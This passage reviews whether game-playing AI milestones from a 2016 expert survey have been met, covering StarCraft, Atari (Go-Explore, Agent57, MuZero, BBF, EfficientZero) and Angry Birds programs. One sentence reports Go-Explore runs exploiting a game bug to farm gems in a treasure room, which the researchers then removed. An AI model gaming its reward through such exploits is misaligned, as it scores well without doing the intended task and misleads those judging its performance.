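Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted only two of the 2016 milestones as met by January 2022, and StarCraft was not one of them. In their 2019 survey, they asked when tasks would be "achieved and made public" rather than when they would be feasible, to make the answers easier to check. By that standard the StarCraft milestone is clearly unmet. Whether it was feasible by mid-2022, the pooled median forecast in the 2016 survey, is a matter of judgement.

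Expectations had been high after the wins against TLO and MaNa. In early 2019, Korzekwa asked 20 friends and colleagues when a program would clearly surpass the best humans while seeing only screen pixels and playing at human-level speed. Their median answer was two years. No program appears to have reached this demanding target.

### StarCraft programs after AlphaStar

Other researchers continued to train programs in leagues. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source project that ran its main league for 57 days and tested the resulting program against four Master and Grandmaster players. The Grandmasters praised its varied strategies, and one comment called its handling of the economy "professional". Matches against four players at this level can't show how it would do against the best professionals.

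More recent work has used language models, which learn mainly from text. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) presents a program that plays as Protoss and uses a method called chain of summarization. Thirty players from the Master and Grandmaster leagues, including some professionals, took part in the experiments. The researchers compared the units the program built in 30 games with those professionals chose at tournaments in 2015, 2020 and 2023. They also highlighted its attention to scouting and defence. Such comparisons help assess whether a language model's strategy is sensible. They reveal little about who would win, because a player can choose the right army and still lose through poor control.

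As of 2026, no program appears to have beaten a top-ten player in a published match under normal tournament conditions, and none seems to play at that level from the screen image. Levermore's account of the Serral games describes the closest result, but Serral played with a handicap and the program did not use video. The absence of such a win since then may be partly due to a lack of attempts, since AlphaStar had already given DeepMind its main success and a small further improvement would require a lot of computing.

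## Playing every Atari game, including those that need planning

AlphaStar began its training on nearly a million recordings of people playing StarCraft. The all-Atari milestone probably rules out using such recordings, because a program has to outperform professional game testers on every game "using no game-specific knowledge".

By the end of 2019, the best programs beat the professional reference score on most of the 57 games researchers normally used. The *Agent57* paper (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) counts 51 such games for MuZero and 52 for R2D2, both from DeepMind. On the remaining games, these programs often learned nothing.

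These games were hard because their rewards were rare or delayed. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye and Venture, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run and depends on the total time, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. The penalty for missing the second gate therefore arrives much later, as part of a total that doesn't show which mistake caused it. MuZero scored −29,968 on Skiing, far worse than the −17,098 from random play.

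### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The player controls an explorer who starts on a platform near the top of an underground room. The first reward is for picking up a key on the other side of the room. To reach it, he has to:

1. climb down a ladder
2. jump to a hanging rope
3. jump from the rope to a ledge
4. climb down a second ladder
5. run back across the floor and jump over a rolling skull
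6. climb a third ladder and jump to the key

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) write in *Go-Explore* that rewards in the game are hundreds of precise actions apart.

If random button presses completed each stage one time in 20 (an invented figure), the chance of completing all six in a row would be (1/20)⁶, or one in 64 million. At ten seconds an attempt, a program would need about 20 years of continuous play, on average, to succeed once. Random play averages 0 points on this game, but it averages 1.7 in Breakout, which is enough for a program to start learning.

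The program can't improve gradually either. If it happens to climb down the first ladder, its score doesn't change, so it doesn't learn to repeat the move. Programs without a special exploration method scored at most 2,500 points on the game, even with up to 22 billion frames of practice, and never finished the first level. Searching ahead in the emulator did not help. UCT, a standard search method, scored 0 because there were too many possible sequences of actions to try.

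### Rewards for novelty

One solution is to give the program extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The program then learns from:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

A larger β (beta) makes the program explore more. A simple bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the program has been in that situation. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The program now gets a bonus for climbing down the ladder, and once that becomes routine, it gets a larger one for reaching the rope.

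Counting visits is difficult when the screen almost never repeats exactly. Never Give Up, a DeepMind program from early 2020, instead estimated how unfamiliar each screen was:

novelty bonus = r × min(max(α, 1), 5)

r measures how much the current screen differs from those the program has already seen in the same playthrough, and resets when a new one begins. The multiplier α (alpha) measures how unfamiliar the screen is compared with everything the program has seen in training. It is based on the errors of a network trained to predict a fixed but arbitrary output for each screen, which are larger for screens unlike those it was trained on.

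As an example with invented numbers, suppose r is 0.2. If α is 3, the bonus is 0.6. After more practice α might fall to 0.5, but the formula treats anything below 1 as 1, so the bonus falls only to 0.2. The program therefore still earns a small bonus for passing through familiar rooms in each new game, which helps it reach the rooms beyond them.

By the end of 2018, the best programs with novelty bonuses averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, more than twice the tester's 4,753. They still scored nothing on Pitfall. That game has only 32 treasures spread over 255 rooms and many hazards that take away points, so programs learned to stand still or walk back and forth near the start.

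Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two explanations for these failures. The first is that a program can lose track of a promising place. For example, it might start between two mazes, explore half of the western one, then wander into the eastern one and explore all of it. By then it has used up the novelty bonuses on the way to the unexplored half of the western maze, and it may have forgotten the route.

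The second is that a program explores by sometimes acting at random, and these random actions can keep it from getting back to a distant place. If a route takes 300 exact actions and the program acts at random 1% of the time, it will get through without a random action in only about 5% of attempts. At 10%, it will almost never succeed.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore, developed at Uber's AI laboratory, deals with both problems by keeping a record of every place it has reached and returning to one of them before it explores. It repeats four steps:

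1. Choose a place from the record, favouring those it has rarely visited.
2. Return there by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the explorer tends to keep moving in one direction.
4. Save any new places, along with the button presses that led to them. If the program has reached a known place with a higher score or in fewer steps, replace the old entry.

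The 2019 version shrinks each screen to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades, and treats screens that produce the same picture as one place. This requires no knowledge of keys or ladders.

The invented odds from the first room show why saving progress helps so much. A program that must complete six stages in a row, each with a one-in-20 chance of success, needs about 64 million attempts. If it can start each attempt from the furthest point it has reached, it needs about 20 attempts per stage, or 120 in total.

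This procedure, which uses no neural network, finished the first level within 1.2 billion frames in 57 of 100 runs. The successful runs averaged 10.8 hours on a single machine with 22 processor cores. In 51 of them, the highest-scoring sequence exploited a bug that kept the explorer in a treasure room where valuable gems kept appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these sequences before the next stage.

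The output at this point is a list of button presses, which fails as soon as anything in the game changes. A second stage therefore trains a neural network to play from the screen. Training starts the network near the end of a successful sequence and continues until the network scores as well as the sequence did. The starting point then moves back a little, and the process repeats until the network can play from the beginning. Training includes random disturbances, so the network has to learn to recover from mistakes instead of copying the sequence exactly.

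The resulting networks averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) tested a later version of the approach on 11 games that were hard to explore or on which earlier programs had not beaten the human reference. The later version beat the reference on all 11, and it automatically adjusted the size and shading of the shrunken picture for each game.

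It still needed a lot of practice. Each network learned from ten separate explorations of 2 billion frames each, then trained for another 10 billion, for a total of 30 billion frames. Solaris took 10 billion more. The exploration stage found winning sequences for all 55 games the researchers tried, but they trained networks on only the 11 hard ones, because training them on the other 44 would have taken a great deal of computation.

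### The objection to saved games

Loading a saved state makes the game much easier. The professional tester was not allowed to save or reload, and a robot exploring a real building can't jump back to an earlier position. Most of the programs that Go-Explore outscored were also trained with randomness in the game, while Go-Explore explored a fully predictable version.

Ecoffet and colleagues replied that this depends on what the Atari games are meant to represent. Robots often train in simulators, which people can pause, save and reload. If the final program works reliably in the real world, it matters little whether its training was realistic. For the final test, the researchers ran Go-Explore's networks from the start of the game, with random disturbances and no saved states. They agreed that a program must learn without saving and reloading when a task has no simulator, and they suggested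 separate benchmarks for tasks with and without simulators.

Their own example of a robot crossing a busy road shows a risk of this approach. By saving after every lucky step, the robot can find a route straight through the traffic, which it takes instead of a longer route over a bridge. The cars will be in different places next time, so no amount of training will make the short route safe.

The 2020 work also included a version that never loads a saved state. It trains a network to return to a place by way of intermediate places, with a reward of 1 for reaching each intermediate place and 3 for reaching the destination. The network can also aim for new places, and by the end of training this had found about four times as many new places as taking random actions had. This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion.

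However, this version of Go-Explore recorded places by room number and the explorer's position, and in Montezuma's Revenge also by level and which keys he held. The researchers wrote small programs to read these facts from the screen, which gave it game-specific knowledge. Another version used both this knowledge and saved states, and it averaged 1.7 million points on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Every published experiment used at least one of these two kinds of help, so Go-Explore is weaker evidence for the milestone than its scores suggest.

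### Agent57

Agent57 didn't use saved states or facts about particular games. It built on Never Give Up, which did well on the games that need exploration but played others badly. Never Give Up did no better than random play in Surround, where players try to trap each other. Exploring more helps in Montezuma's Revenge but wastes time in a game that gives points for every shot.

Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies at once, ranging from very exploratory to purely score-seeking. Each has its own weight β on the novelty bonus, from 0 to 0.3, and its own discount factor γ, from 0.99 to 0.9999. The discount factor determines how much distant rewards matter. For a reward 1,000 actions away, about 67 seconds of play:

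- with γ = 0.99, it counts for about 0.004% of its value
- with γ = 0.9999, it counts for about 90%

A policy with the lower value of γ effectively ignores the final result in Skiing. The score-seeking policies have higher values of γ, and the exploratory ones have lower values because novelty bonuses arrive frequently.

For each policy, the program estimates the value of an action in two parts:

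value = expected game reward + β × expected novelty bonus

Separate networks estimate the two parts. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this design in a simple room with one coin, where taking the coin ended the game. The score-seeking policy should go straight to the coin, while the exploratory one should avoid it and visit the rest of the room. When the novelty bonus was large, a single network had trouble learning both policies, but two networks learned them. Using two networks also raised the program's score on Surround from the level of random play to nearly the maximum.

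### The controller

A controller decides which of the 32 policies to use in each game. It treats them like slot machines with unknown payouts. Half of the time it picks one at random, and otherwise it picks the policy with the highest value of:

average recent score + √(1/N)

N is the number of times the controller has recently tried that policy, so the second term gives rarely tried policies a better chance. Suppose one policy averages 10.0 over 25 games and another averages 9.8 over four. Their totals are 10.2 and 10.3, so the controller tries the second again. It uses only recent games because a policy that was useless early in training may become the best one later.

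In Skiing, the controller soon settled on the policy with the longest horizon. In Gravitar and several other games, it favoured exploratory policies at first and score-seeking ones later. Giving R2D2 the long horizon for every game made its overall performance much worse.

"Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark" also reports a test of R2D2 with a controller that chose only between discount factors, with no novelty bonus. This version beat the human reference on 54 games, failing only on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, and had a higher average score than Agent57. The novelty bonus therefore seems to have been essential on very few games, but a program needs it to beat the human reference on every game.

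Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames. It passed the last game, Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. The human tester had practised each game for about two hours.

### MuZero, and what counts as planning

The survey question described Frostbite as a game that requires "planning to achieve sub-goals". Planning ordinarily means thinking through possible actions and their consequences before choosing one. Of the programs discussed here, MuZero comes closest to this.

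MuZero learns a model of the game and uses it, instead of the emulator, to look ahead. One part of its network turns recent screens into a list of numbers that represents the situation. Another predicts how those numbers will change after each possible action and what reward will follow. A third estimates which actions are promising and how good the situation is. Before each action, MuZero uses these predictions to explore many possible continuations, focusing on the promising ones.

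With about 20 billion frames of practice, it reached extraordinary scores on some games, including 27,469% of the human level on Beam Rider. It did very badly on the hard ones:

| Game | Human tester | MuZero | Agent57 | Go-Explore (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 9,352 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 0 | 18,756 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 15,300 | 79,716 | 95,756 |
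| Skiing | −4,337 | −29,968 | −4,203 | −3,660 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 57 | 44,200 | 19,671 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0.4 | 2,624 | 2,281 |

The Go-Explore column is for the version that used saved states but no game-specific knowledge. That version's tests included more randomness than Agent57's, so the last two columns are only roughly comparable.

MuZero fails on Montezuma's Revenge because it can only predict rewards of a kind it has encountered. If it has never picked up the key, it predicts no reward from any sequence of moves it searches, so the search doesn't favor the one that leads down the ladder.

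Agent57 succeeded without looking ahead to compare possible sequences of actions. At each step, it takes the action with the highest estimated value, as the deep Q-network did. Its behaviour can look planned because those estimates reflect the long-term results of earlier play. Go-Explore's main version doesn't predict the results of its actions either. The version that walks back through a series of places does pursue sub-goals, but it takes them from routes that worked before rather than working out, for example, that a locked door needs a key.

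The survey question asked only for better scores than the testers', and mentioned planning to explain why some games were hard. Agent57's scores should therefore count even if it did not plan. On Frostbite, it scored 541,281 against the tester's 4,335. A judge who thinks the milestone requires planning would still reject it. The scores also show that a game can seem to require planning without being a good test of it.

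### Grace's four questions

On 1 April 2020, just after DeepMind announced the Agent57 result, Grace considered whether Agent57 had met the survey's milestone. She divided the problem into four questions.

She first asked whether the program had outperformed professional game testers. She thought it had on at least 49 games, because the human scores for those games came from DeepMind's 2015 tests with a professional. She was less sure where the scores for the other eight came from but assumed they met a similar standard.

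She had the impression that Agent57 used no game-specific knowledge, though she did not know the technical details well and asked for other opinions. The paper supports this impression, since Agent57 used the same settings on every game and had to learn the rules of each from scratch. However, the researchers compared their design changes on ten of the 57 games on which they reported success, including the hardest ones, so this was not the test on games not used in development that Bellemare and colleagues had wanted.

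The third question was whether 57 games counted as "all Atari games". Grace guessed that most respondents had in mind either these games or all Atari 2600 games. Since Bellemare and colleagues had drawn 50 of the 57 largely at random, she thought a well-funded laboratory could probably extend the result to the console's other games within a year. Respondents were forecasting when the task would be feasible, so that would be enough.

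Finally, she considered whether the result had any other problems. She knew of none but suggested waiting a few weeks to see if others found one. She concluded that the milestone was more likely than not already feasible, nearly five years before the survey's pooled median. A 2023 review reached the opposite conclusion.

Go-Explore's success on Montezuma's Revenge did not settle a Metaculus question about the game. The question allowed only 50 million frames of practice, and Go-Explore had used 24 times as many, according to Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*.

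### How good was the human tester?

Marin Toromanoff and colleagues had already objected in 2019 to calling Atari programs superhuman. They argued that the human scores normally used as a baseline were too low and that researchers should compare programs with human world records instead.

The scores support this criticism. In Double Dunk, Tennis and Fishing Derby, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The reference scores are −16.4, −8.3 and −38.7, so the professional was losing all three games to the console. In Montezuma's Revenge, expert players average 34,900 points, over seven times the usual reference. Agent57 scored about a quarter of that average and less than 1% of the world record.

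The human reference score is much stronger in other games. In Skiing, the tester scored −4,337, fairly close to the best possible score of −3,272. "Human level" can therefore mean near-perfect play in one game and poor play in another.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accepted that the reference may underestimate what people can do, but considered it a measure of reasonable performance. They also agreed that programs were far from the best possible scores on some games. This criticism matters more for claims that Agent57 is superhuman than for the milestone, because the survey asked about professional testers instead of champions.

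A difference in playing time is more of a problem. The tester's games lasted at most five minutes, while Agent57's could last half an hour and Go-Explore's could last 400,000 frames, or nearly two hours. In many Atari games, points accumulate for as long as the player survives, so a program that avoided dying could beat the tester partly by playing longer. This can't explain scores a hundred times as high as the tester's, but it could matter where the scores were close.

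Some of Agent57's scores were close to the human level, including 101% of it on Skiing and about 115% on Private Eye, on the normalised scale. Both scores varied considerably between training runs. The researchers averaged six runs and reported the highest point that this average reached during training, which tends to slightly overstate a fluctuating score. Agent57 probably matched the tester on Skiing, but the evidence that it was better is weak.

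### Sticky actions

Atari games are predictable enough for a program to succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses. To guard against this, DeepMind usually made the program wait for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of each game. The wait changes where enemies are when play begins, but everything after that is still predictable.

Many researchers prefer "sticky actions", which Machado and colleagues recommended in 2018. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of ignoring the program's new action and repeating the previous one. People also press buttons slightly late or hold them too long, and the games were designed for human players, so such small errors should not make a game impossible.

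Agent57 was tested without sticky actions. Ecoffet and colleagues left it out of their list of the best earlier results because they considered its test easier and mostly deterministic. In their own early experiments, removing sticky actions had greatly simplified the problem.

Testing Agent57 without sticky actions is defensible, because real consoles don't have them, the human tester did not face them, and the survey question did not mention them. Agent57's settings also list a 1% chance of a random action during evaluation. The program chooses about 27,000 actions in a half-hour game, so roughly 270 of them would be random, and a program that had only memorised one long sequence would soon fail. The easier test probably raised Agent57's scores, but it is unlikely to explain most of its success.

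By 2020, programs playing with sticky actions had together beaten the human reference on 55 games. Go-Explore covered the 11 hardest, and several older programs covered the rest. The survey question does not clearly require a single program to win every game, though most people would probably expect that.

### The benchmark since 2020

Later work made Agent57's result look less like a one-off. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a program called MEME that passed the human reference after about 390 million frames, whereas Agent57 took 78 billion, about 200 times as many.

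On the first 12 of the 57 games in alphabetical order, Agent57 still scored below the human reference on nine after a billion frames, while MEME scored above it on all 12 after 200 million. In Alien, where the human tester scored 7,128, Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion frames and MEME scored 83,683. Even 390 million frames is about 75 days of continuous play, so MEME still learned far more slowly than a person.

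Beating the testers is no longer a useful goal for new programs. Researchers now mainly use the Atari games to compare how much practice or computing different methods need. They still use the old human scores, so the problems with those scores also affect current results.

Some researchers have moved from emulators to physical equipment. In 2025 Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the game programmer John Carmack, demonstrated a system that watches the screen through a camera and uses motors to move a real joystick. The game continues while the program computes its next move, the joystick takes time to respond, and nobody can load a saved state or run the console at a hundred times normal speed. At normal speed on one machine, Agent57's training on Skiing would take four decades. No program appears to have beaten the professional scores on all 57 games with this kind of equipment.

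## Learning an Atari game in twenty minutes

The all-Atari milestone has no limit on practice, so a program could play Skiing for 41 years and still meet it. The survey's half-of-Atari task allows only 20 minutes of training play on each game, but its performance standard is much lower. The program has to outperform human novices on 50% of the games, again with no game-specific knowledge.

A program can be very good at playing Atari games but bad at learning them quickly, or the reverse. MEME, the faster successor to Agent57, beats the professional reference score on all 57 games but needs about 75 days of play. A program that learned the basics of 30 games in 20 minutes each could meet the half-of-Atari milestone without playing any of them well.

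Most Atari programs choose an action once every four frames, so the allowance works out as:

- 20 minutes × 60 seconds × 60 frames = 72,000 frames
- 72,000 / 4 = 18,000 decisions

The usual test of fast learning, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games. That is 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play per game, 5.6 times as much as the milestone allows. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues note in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) that this roughly matches the two hours of practice the professional tester had. Both limits apply only to play, so a program may compute for hours on the experience it collects.

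### Practising in a predicted game

SimPLe (2019), an early program for this test, plays the game for a while and trains a network to predict the next screen and reward from recent screens and the chosen action. It can then practise inside these predictions for any length of time, because simulated play does not count towards the limit.

SimPLe's errors build up because each predicted screen becomes the input for the next prediction. After enough steps, the program is practising a game that no longer matches the real one. SimPLe's median score was 14% of the tester's level, but it beat the tester on two games, Crazy Climber and Krull.

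EfficientZero (2021) builds on MuZero, which looks ahead using a learned model of the game. MuZero does badly with only 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play, reaching a median of 23%. Its model learns by predicting rewards, good actions and the value of a situation, and so little play contains few rewards to learn from.

EfficientZero gets an extra training signal from every step, so it can learn how the game works even from steps that earn no points. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the program turns the current screen into a list of numbers and predicts how they will change after an action. It then turns the actual next screen into numbers too, and training moves the prediction closer to the real list.

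This and other changes raised the median to 109% and the number of games above the tester to 14. The median is a good summary because the milestone requires beating the tester at half the games. With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th best results. For EfficientZero these were Pong, at 116%, and Q*bert, at 102%. Its next best game, Freeway, was at 74%. Schwarzer and colleagues list a slightly higher Q*bert score, which gives a median of 112%.

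### A larger network, trained harder

Schwarzer and colleagues' program, BBF, estimates the value of each action, as the deep Q-network did, without predicting screens or searching ahead. Its network is much larger, and it learns far more from each step. It updates its weights eight times per decision, 32 times as often as the deep Q-network, which updated once every four decisions.

A large network trained this intensively on so little play tends to fit its early experience too closely and then stop adapting. When the researchers enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor without other changes, its performance collapsed. To counter this, BBF partly resets its network after every 40,000 updates. It moves the weights of the image-processing layers halfway towards random values, replaces those of the later layers completely, and then relearns from its stored experience.

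After each reset, BBF gradually raises its discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997, which gives distant rewards more weight. A reward 100 decisions away counts for about 5% of its value at first and about 74% by the end. BBF also learns to predict its own internal description of future screens, much as EfficientZero does, and it performed substantially worse without this task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as the most important component, followed by the extra updates and the resets.

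BBF's interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 104.5%. Schwarzer and colleagues call this superhuman, but BBF scored lower than the tester on 14 of the 26 games. On Private Eye it scored 40.5 points, while the tester scored 69,571. Its main advantage over EfficientZero was that it needed less computation. BBF took about ten hours on half a graphics processor, while EfficientZero used four graphics processors and about 512 CPU cores for 8.5 hours.

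### Results since BBF

Several newer programs use SimPLe's idea with better predictors. IRIS and STORM use transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and DIAMOND uses diffusion, a method best known for generating images. These programs often have high mean scores but low medians. DIAMOND, for example, has a mean of 146% and a median of 37%.

EfficientZero V2 changed how the program learns from old experience. A program that improves quickly soon plays better than it did in its own records, so the rewards in those records understate what it could now achieve. V2 estimates the value of an old situation by searching forward from it with the current model. *EfficientZero V2* reports a median score of 129% and lists scores above the tester's on 15 games. A year later, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still described the program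 as the state of the art.

*DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a higher mean than DIAMOND and nearly twice its median. However, its researchers changed a setting for one game, Freeway, to make the program's choices much less random. In Freeway, the player earns a point only by crossing the whole road, which random play almost never does. A strict judge could call this change game-specific knowledge. EfficientZero V2 scored zero on Freeway.

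In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a new source of error. When an action earns points, the network tends to overestimate the value of repeating it in the next situation, which then raises its estimate for the action in the first situation. Their program breaks this loop by excluding that action when it calculates the target. This clearly helped on Alien but made little difference on three other games. The program as a whole beat the tester on 14 games, more than any other program in the paper's comparison, which left out both versions of EfficientZero.

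The table gives results after 100,000 decisions on each game.

| Program | Year | Median | Mean | Games above the tester (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 14% | 44% | 2 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 109% | 195% | 14 |
| IRIS | 2022 | 29% | 105% | 9 |
| BBF | 2023 | 92% | 225% | 12 |
| STORM | 2023 | 58% | 127% | 10 |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 37% | 146% | 11 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 129% | 243% | 15 |
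| *DyMoDreamer* | 2025 | 71% | 157% | not given |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 105% | 180% | 14 |

EfficientZero V2 has the highest median and mean of these programs, and the 2025 and 2026 results do not pass it. Progress on this test seems to have slowed, though many researchers now care as much about how much compute a program uses as about its score. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the estimates of five BBF networks so that some of their errors would cancel out. This raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96% but took about eight times as much compute. Both figures are for a version of BBF that uses less compute, with two updates per decision. A single network of roughly the same total size scored 72%.

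### From two hours to twenty minutes

Three programs in the table have beaten a professional on more than half of the 26 games, but they had 5.6 times the practice the milestone allows. These scores do not show how well the programs played after 20 minutes of practice. Learning is often uneven, and a program may score almost nothing until it discovers how to earn points.

Schwarzer and colleagues come closest to a 20-minute test, suggesting that programs be compared after 20,000 or 50,000 decisions, or about 22 or 56 minutes of play. By 50,000 decisions, the version of BBF that uses less compute had overtaken the final scores of several recent programs, including IRIS. IRIS's interquartile mean was 50%, so by that measure BBF was above half the tester's level in under an hour. BBF also played with sticky actions, which the other programs did not face. Its result after 22 minutes was presumably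 lower, and an average of this kind does not give the number of games won.

The choice of games also matters. Half of the games means 13 on the list of 26, but 29 on the usual list of 57. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe the 26 as games that do not need advanced exploration or memory, although they include Private Eye, which many programs failed at even with far more practice. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 games outside the list and found them significantly harder. BBF still roughly matched the deep Q-network on those games, with one five-hundredth of its training data.

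### Who counts as a novice?

Atari 100k takes its human scores from a practised professional, which makes it harder than the milestone in this respect. In Seaquest, EfficientZero V2 scored 1,974, under 5% of the professional's score. But every program in Wang and colleagues' comparison, including MuZero with 208, beat Bellemare and colleagues' beginner, who averaged 156.

The Frostbite scores suggest the opposite. In Lake and colleagues' informal test, two people scored 3,520 and 4,060 within about five minutes. BBF scored 2,385 after nearly two hours, and EfficientZero V2 scored 1,136. If these two people count as novices, both programs fail on this game even with the extra practice.

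Suppose novices typically reached half of the tester's normalised score (an invented figure). BBF's two-hour scores would beat theirs on 17 of the 26 games, and EfficientZero V2's would on 16. If novices reached a quarter of the tester's score, those counts would rise to 21 and 20, respectively. The milestone does not specify how much practice the novices should have, and people may score far worse in their first game than in their tenth.

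### What people already know

People also start with knowledge that these programs lack. A player expects to be able to climb a ladder, and suspects that spikes are dangerous before losing a life to them. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters. They gave people a simple platform game and changed its appearance to hide the visual information that players normally rely on. Some changes raised the time people needed to finish from about two minutes to more than 20.

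A program that starts with random weights has even less prior knowledge than those players, who still knew what a video game was. As with Frostbite, this makes it hard to compare how well people and programs learn. It matters less for the milestone, which depends only on who plays better after the program has had 20 minutes of practice.

The milestone may even allow programs to start with general knowledge about objects, enemies or platforms, since it rules out only game-specific knowledge. The survey's random-game task explicitly permits training on other games, but this milestone neither permits nor forbids it. If a judge allowed it, the programs in the table would be a poor guide to what is feasible, because they start each game without prior knowledge.

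### Has a program met the milestone?

None of these results meets the milestone as worded, because none compares a program with novices after 20 minutes of play. The survey asked whether the task is feasible, which is harder to judge. The two-hour results against a professional make it plausible that a well-resourced laboratory could now beat real novices on half the games, especially if the program could train on other games first. But the evidence is too indirect to show whether this was already possible around the end of 2022, the survey's pooled median.

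A 2023 survey asked researchers the same question again. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the task among those that would imply substantial progress in sample efficiency, and the combined forecast gave it at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The organisers had kept every task from the 2016 survey, including any they thought AI had already achieved, so the task's inclusion does not show that AI had yet to achieve it.

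A direct test would take little compute. Schwarzer and colleagues say that 40,000 decisions with the version of BBF that uses less compute take about an hour on half of an A100, a graphics processor used for AI. At that rate, five runs of 18,000 decisions on each of the 57 games would take about 64 hours on one A100. Recruiting enough people who had never played the games would probably be more work.

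## Angry Birds from 2012 to 2026

Angry Birds programs have regularly played against people at the AIBIRDS contest, whereas nobody has compared a program with novices after twenty minutes on Atari. Researchers in the 2016 survey expected Angry Birds to be the first of its five video-game tasks that AI would achieve, with a pooled median forecast of mid-2019. No program had beaten the best human players by 2023, and there does not seem to be a later claim that one has.

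### The rules

AIBIRDS usually takes place at IJCAI, a large annual AI conference. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) describes a knockout tournament of four rounds. In each round, a program has 30 minutes to play eight levels that no team has seen. It can play them in any order and retry them as often as time allows. Its best score on each level counts, but it scores nothing on a level unless it kills every pig.

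Each program runs on a computer with no internet access and receives screenshots of 840 by 480 pixels from a game server. It replies with a mouse drag to fire the slingshot and, for some birds, a tap during the flight. It can't speed up the game, and a level can take two or three minutes to play (Wolter, Haase and Kirsch, 2023, *AI Birds*), so a program gets only about two to five tries at each level in a final.

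After the tournament, the four best programs play against people attending the conference. In 2017, each player had ten minutes for four new levels, and the highest total score won. Conference visitors are probably not "the best human players" that the survey's milestone requires, so beating them all would not be enough to show that a program had met it. But a program that loses to them has clearly not met the milestone.

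### From a screenshot to a shot

Wolter and his co-authors write that their program, BamBirds, starts with the organisers' vision module, which turns the screenshot into a list of objects with their outlines and materials. This usually works well because the game has simple cartoon graphics. The program has to locate the slingshot to within a few pixels, or the bird drops off. The slingshot is always the same size, so it also shows the scale of the scene.

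The program then works out how to hit a chosen point. If a bird leaves the sling at speed v and angle θ, its height y at horizontal distance x is:

y = x tan θ − g x² (1 + tan² θ) / (2v²)

The first term is the height the bird would reach in a straight line, and the second is how far gravity (g) has pulled it down by then. As an example with invented numbers, suppose v is 20 metres per second, g is 10 metres per second squared, and a pig is 32 metres away and 4 metres above the sling. Writing t for tan θ, the equation becomes:

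4 = 32t − 12.8 (1 + t²)

It has two solutions, t = 0.75 and t = 1.75:

| | Low arc | High arc |
|---|---|---|
| Launch angle | 37° | 60° |
| Flight time | 2.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Angle of descent at the pig | 27° | 56° |

There are two arcs because a steeper launch sends the bird higher but also slows its progress towards the pig, which gives gravity more time to pull it down. As the launch angle increases from zero, the bird's height at the 32-metre mark rises to a maximum of 7.2 metres at about 51°, then falls. A pig 4 metres up can therefore be hit at one angle below 51° and another above it. A pig at exactly 7.2 metres can be hit at only one angle, and anything higher is out of reach.

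The low arc is better for knocking down a wall, while the high arc can drop a bird behind one. In this example the high arc is also more sensitive to errors in launch angle. A launch one degree too steep sends the low shot about 0.3 metres above its target and the high shot a metre below.

Predicting what happens after the bird lands is much harder. BamBirds describes the scene as a list of facts, such as "this ice block supports that one" or "this structure protects that pig". Its programmers wrote rules that use these facts to suggest shots. For example, one rule suggests destroying an object that holds up something heavy, which may then fall on a pig. The program also uses formulas fitted to recorded games to estimate how likely a bird is to break through a block or topple a tower.

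The program gives each possible shot a confidence rating. A clear shot at an exposed pig gets full confidence, and a bounce off a wall gets little. It lowers the rating if a later bird would work better.

After every shot, BamBirds compares the bird's actual flight with its prediction and corrects its estimates of the slingshot's position and the scale. It also remembers which shots failed. Wolter and colleagues give the example of a level with a blue bird followed by a yellow one. The yellow bird can break through two wooden pillars and hit the pig. The blue bird can break only one, which brings down stones and makes the level impossible, so the player has to waste the blue bird.

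BamBirds can't predict this, so it gets through the level by trial and error, which takes several minutes. It fires the blue bird at a pillar, fails, and tries something different on its next attempts. Eventually the blue bird hits a stone block, doing little or no damage, and the yellow bird then finishes the level.

### The programs that won

Hand-written strategies have dominated the contest. Datalab, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, won in 2014 and 2015 by switching between four strategies: aiming at as many pigs as possible, at the buildings protecting them, at boxes of TNT, or at round blocks that might roll. Eagle's Wing, the 2017 winner, had five strategies and used machine learning on a small set of practice levels to estimate which would work best. It beat BamBirds in the 2018 final, according to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High* (2018).

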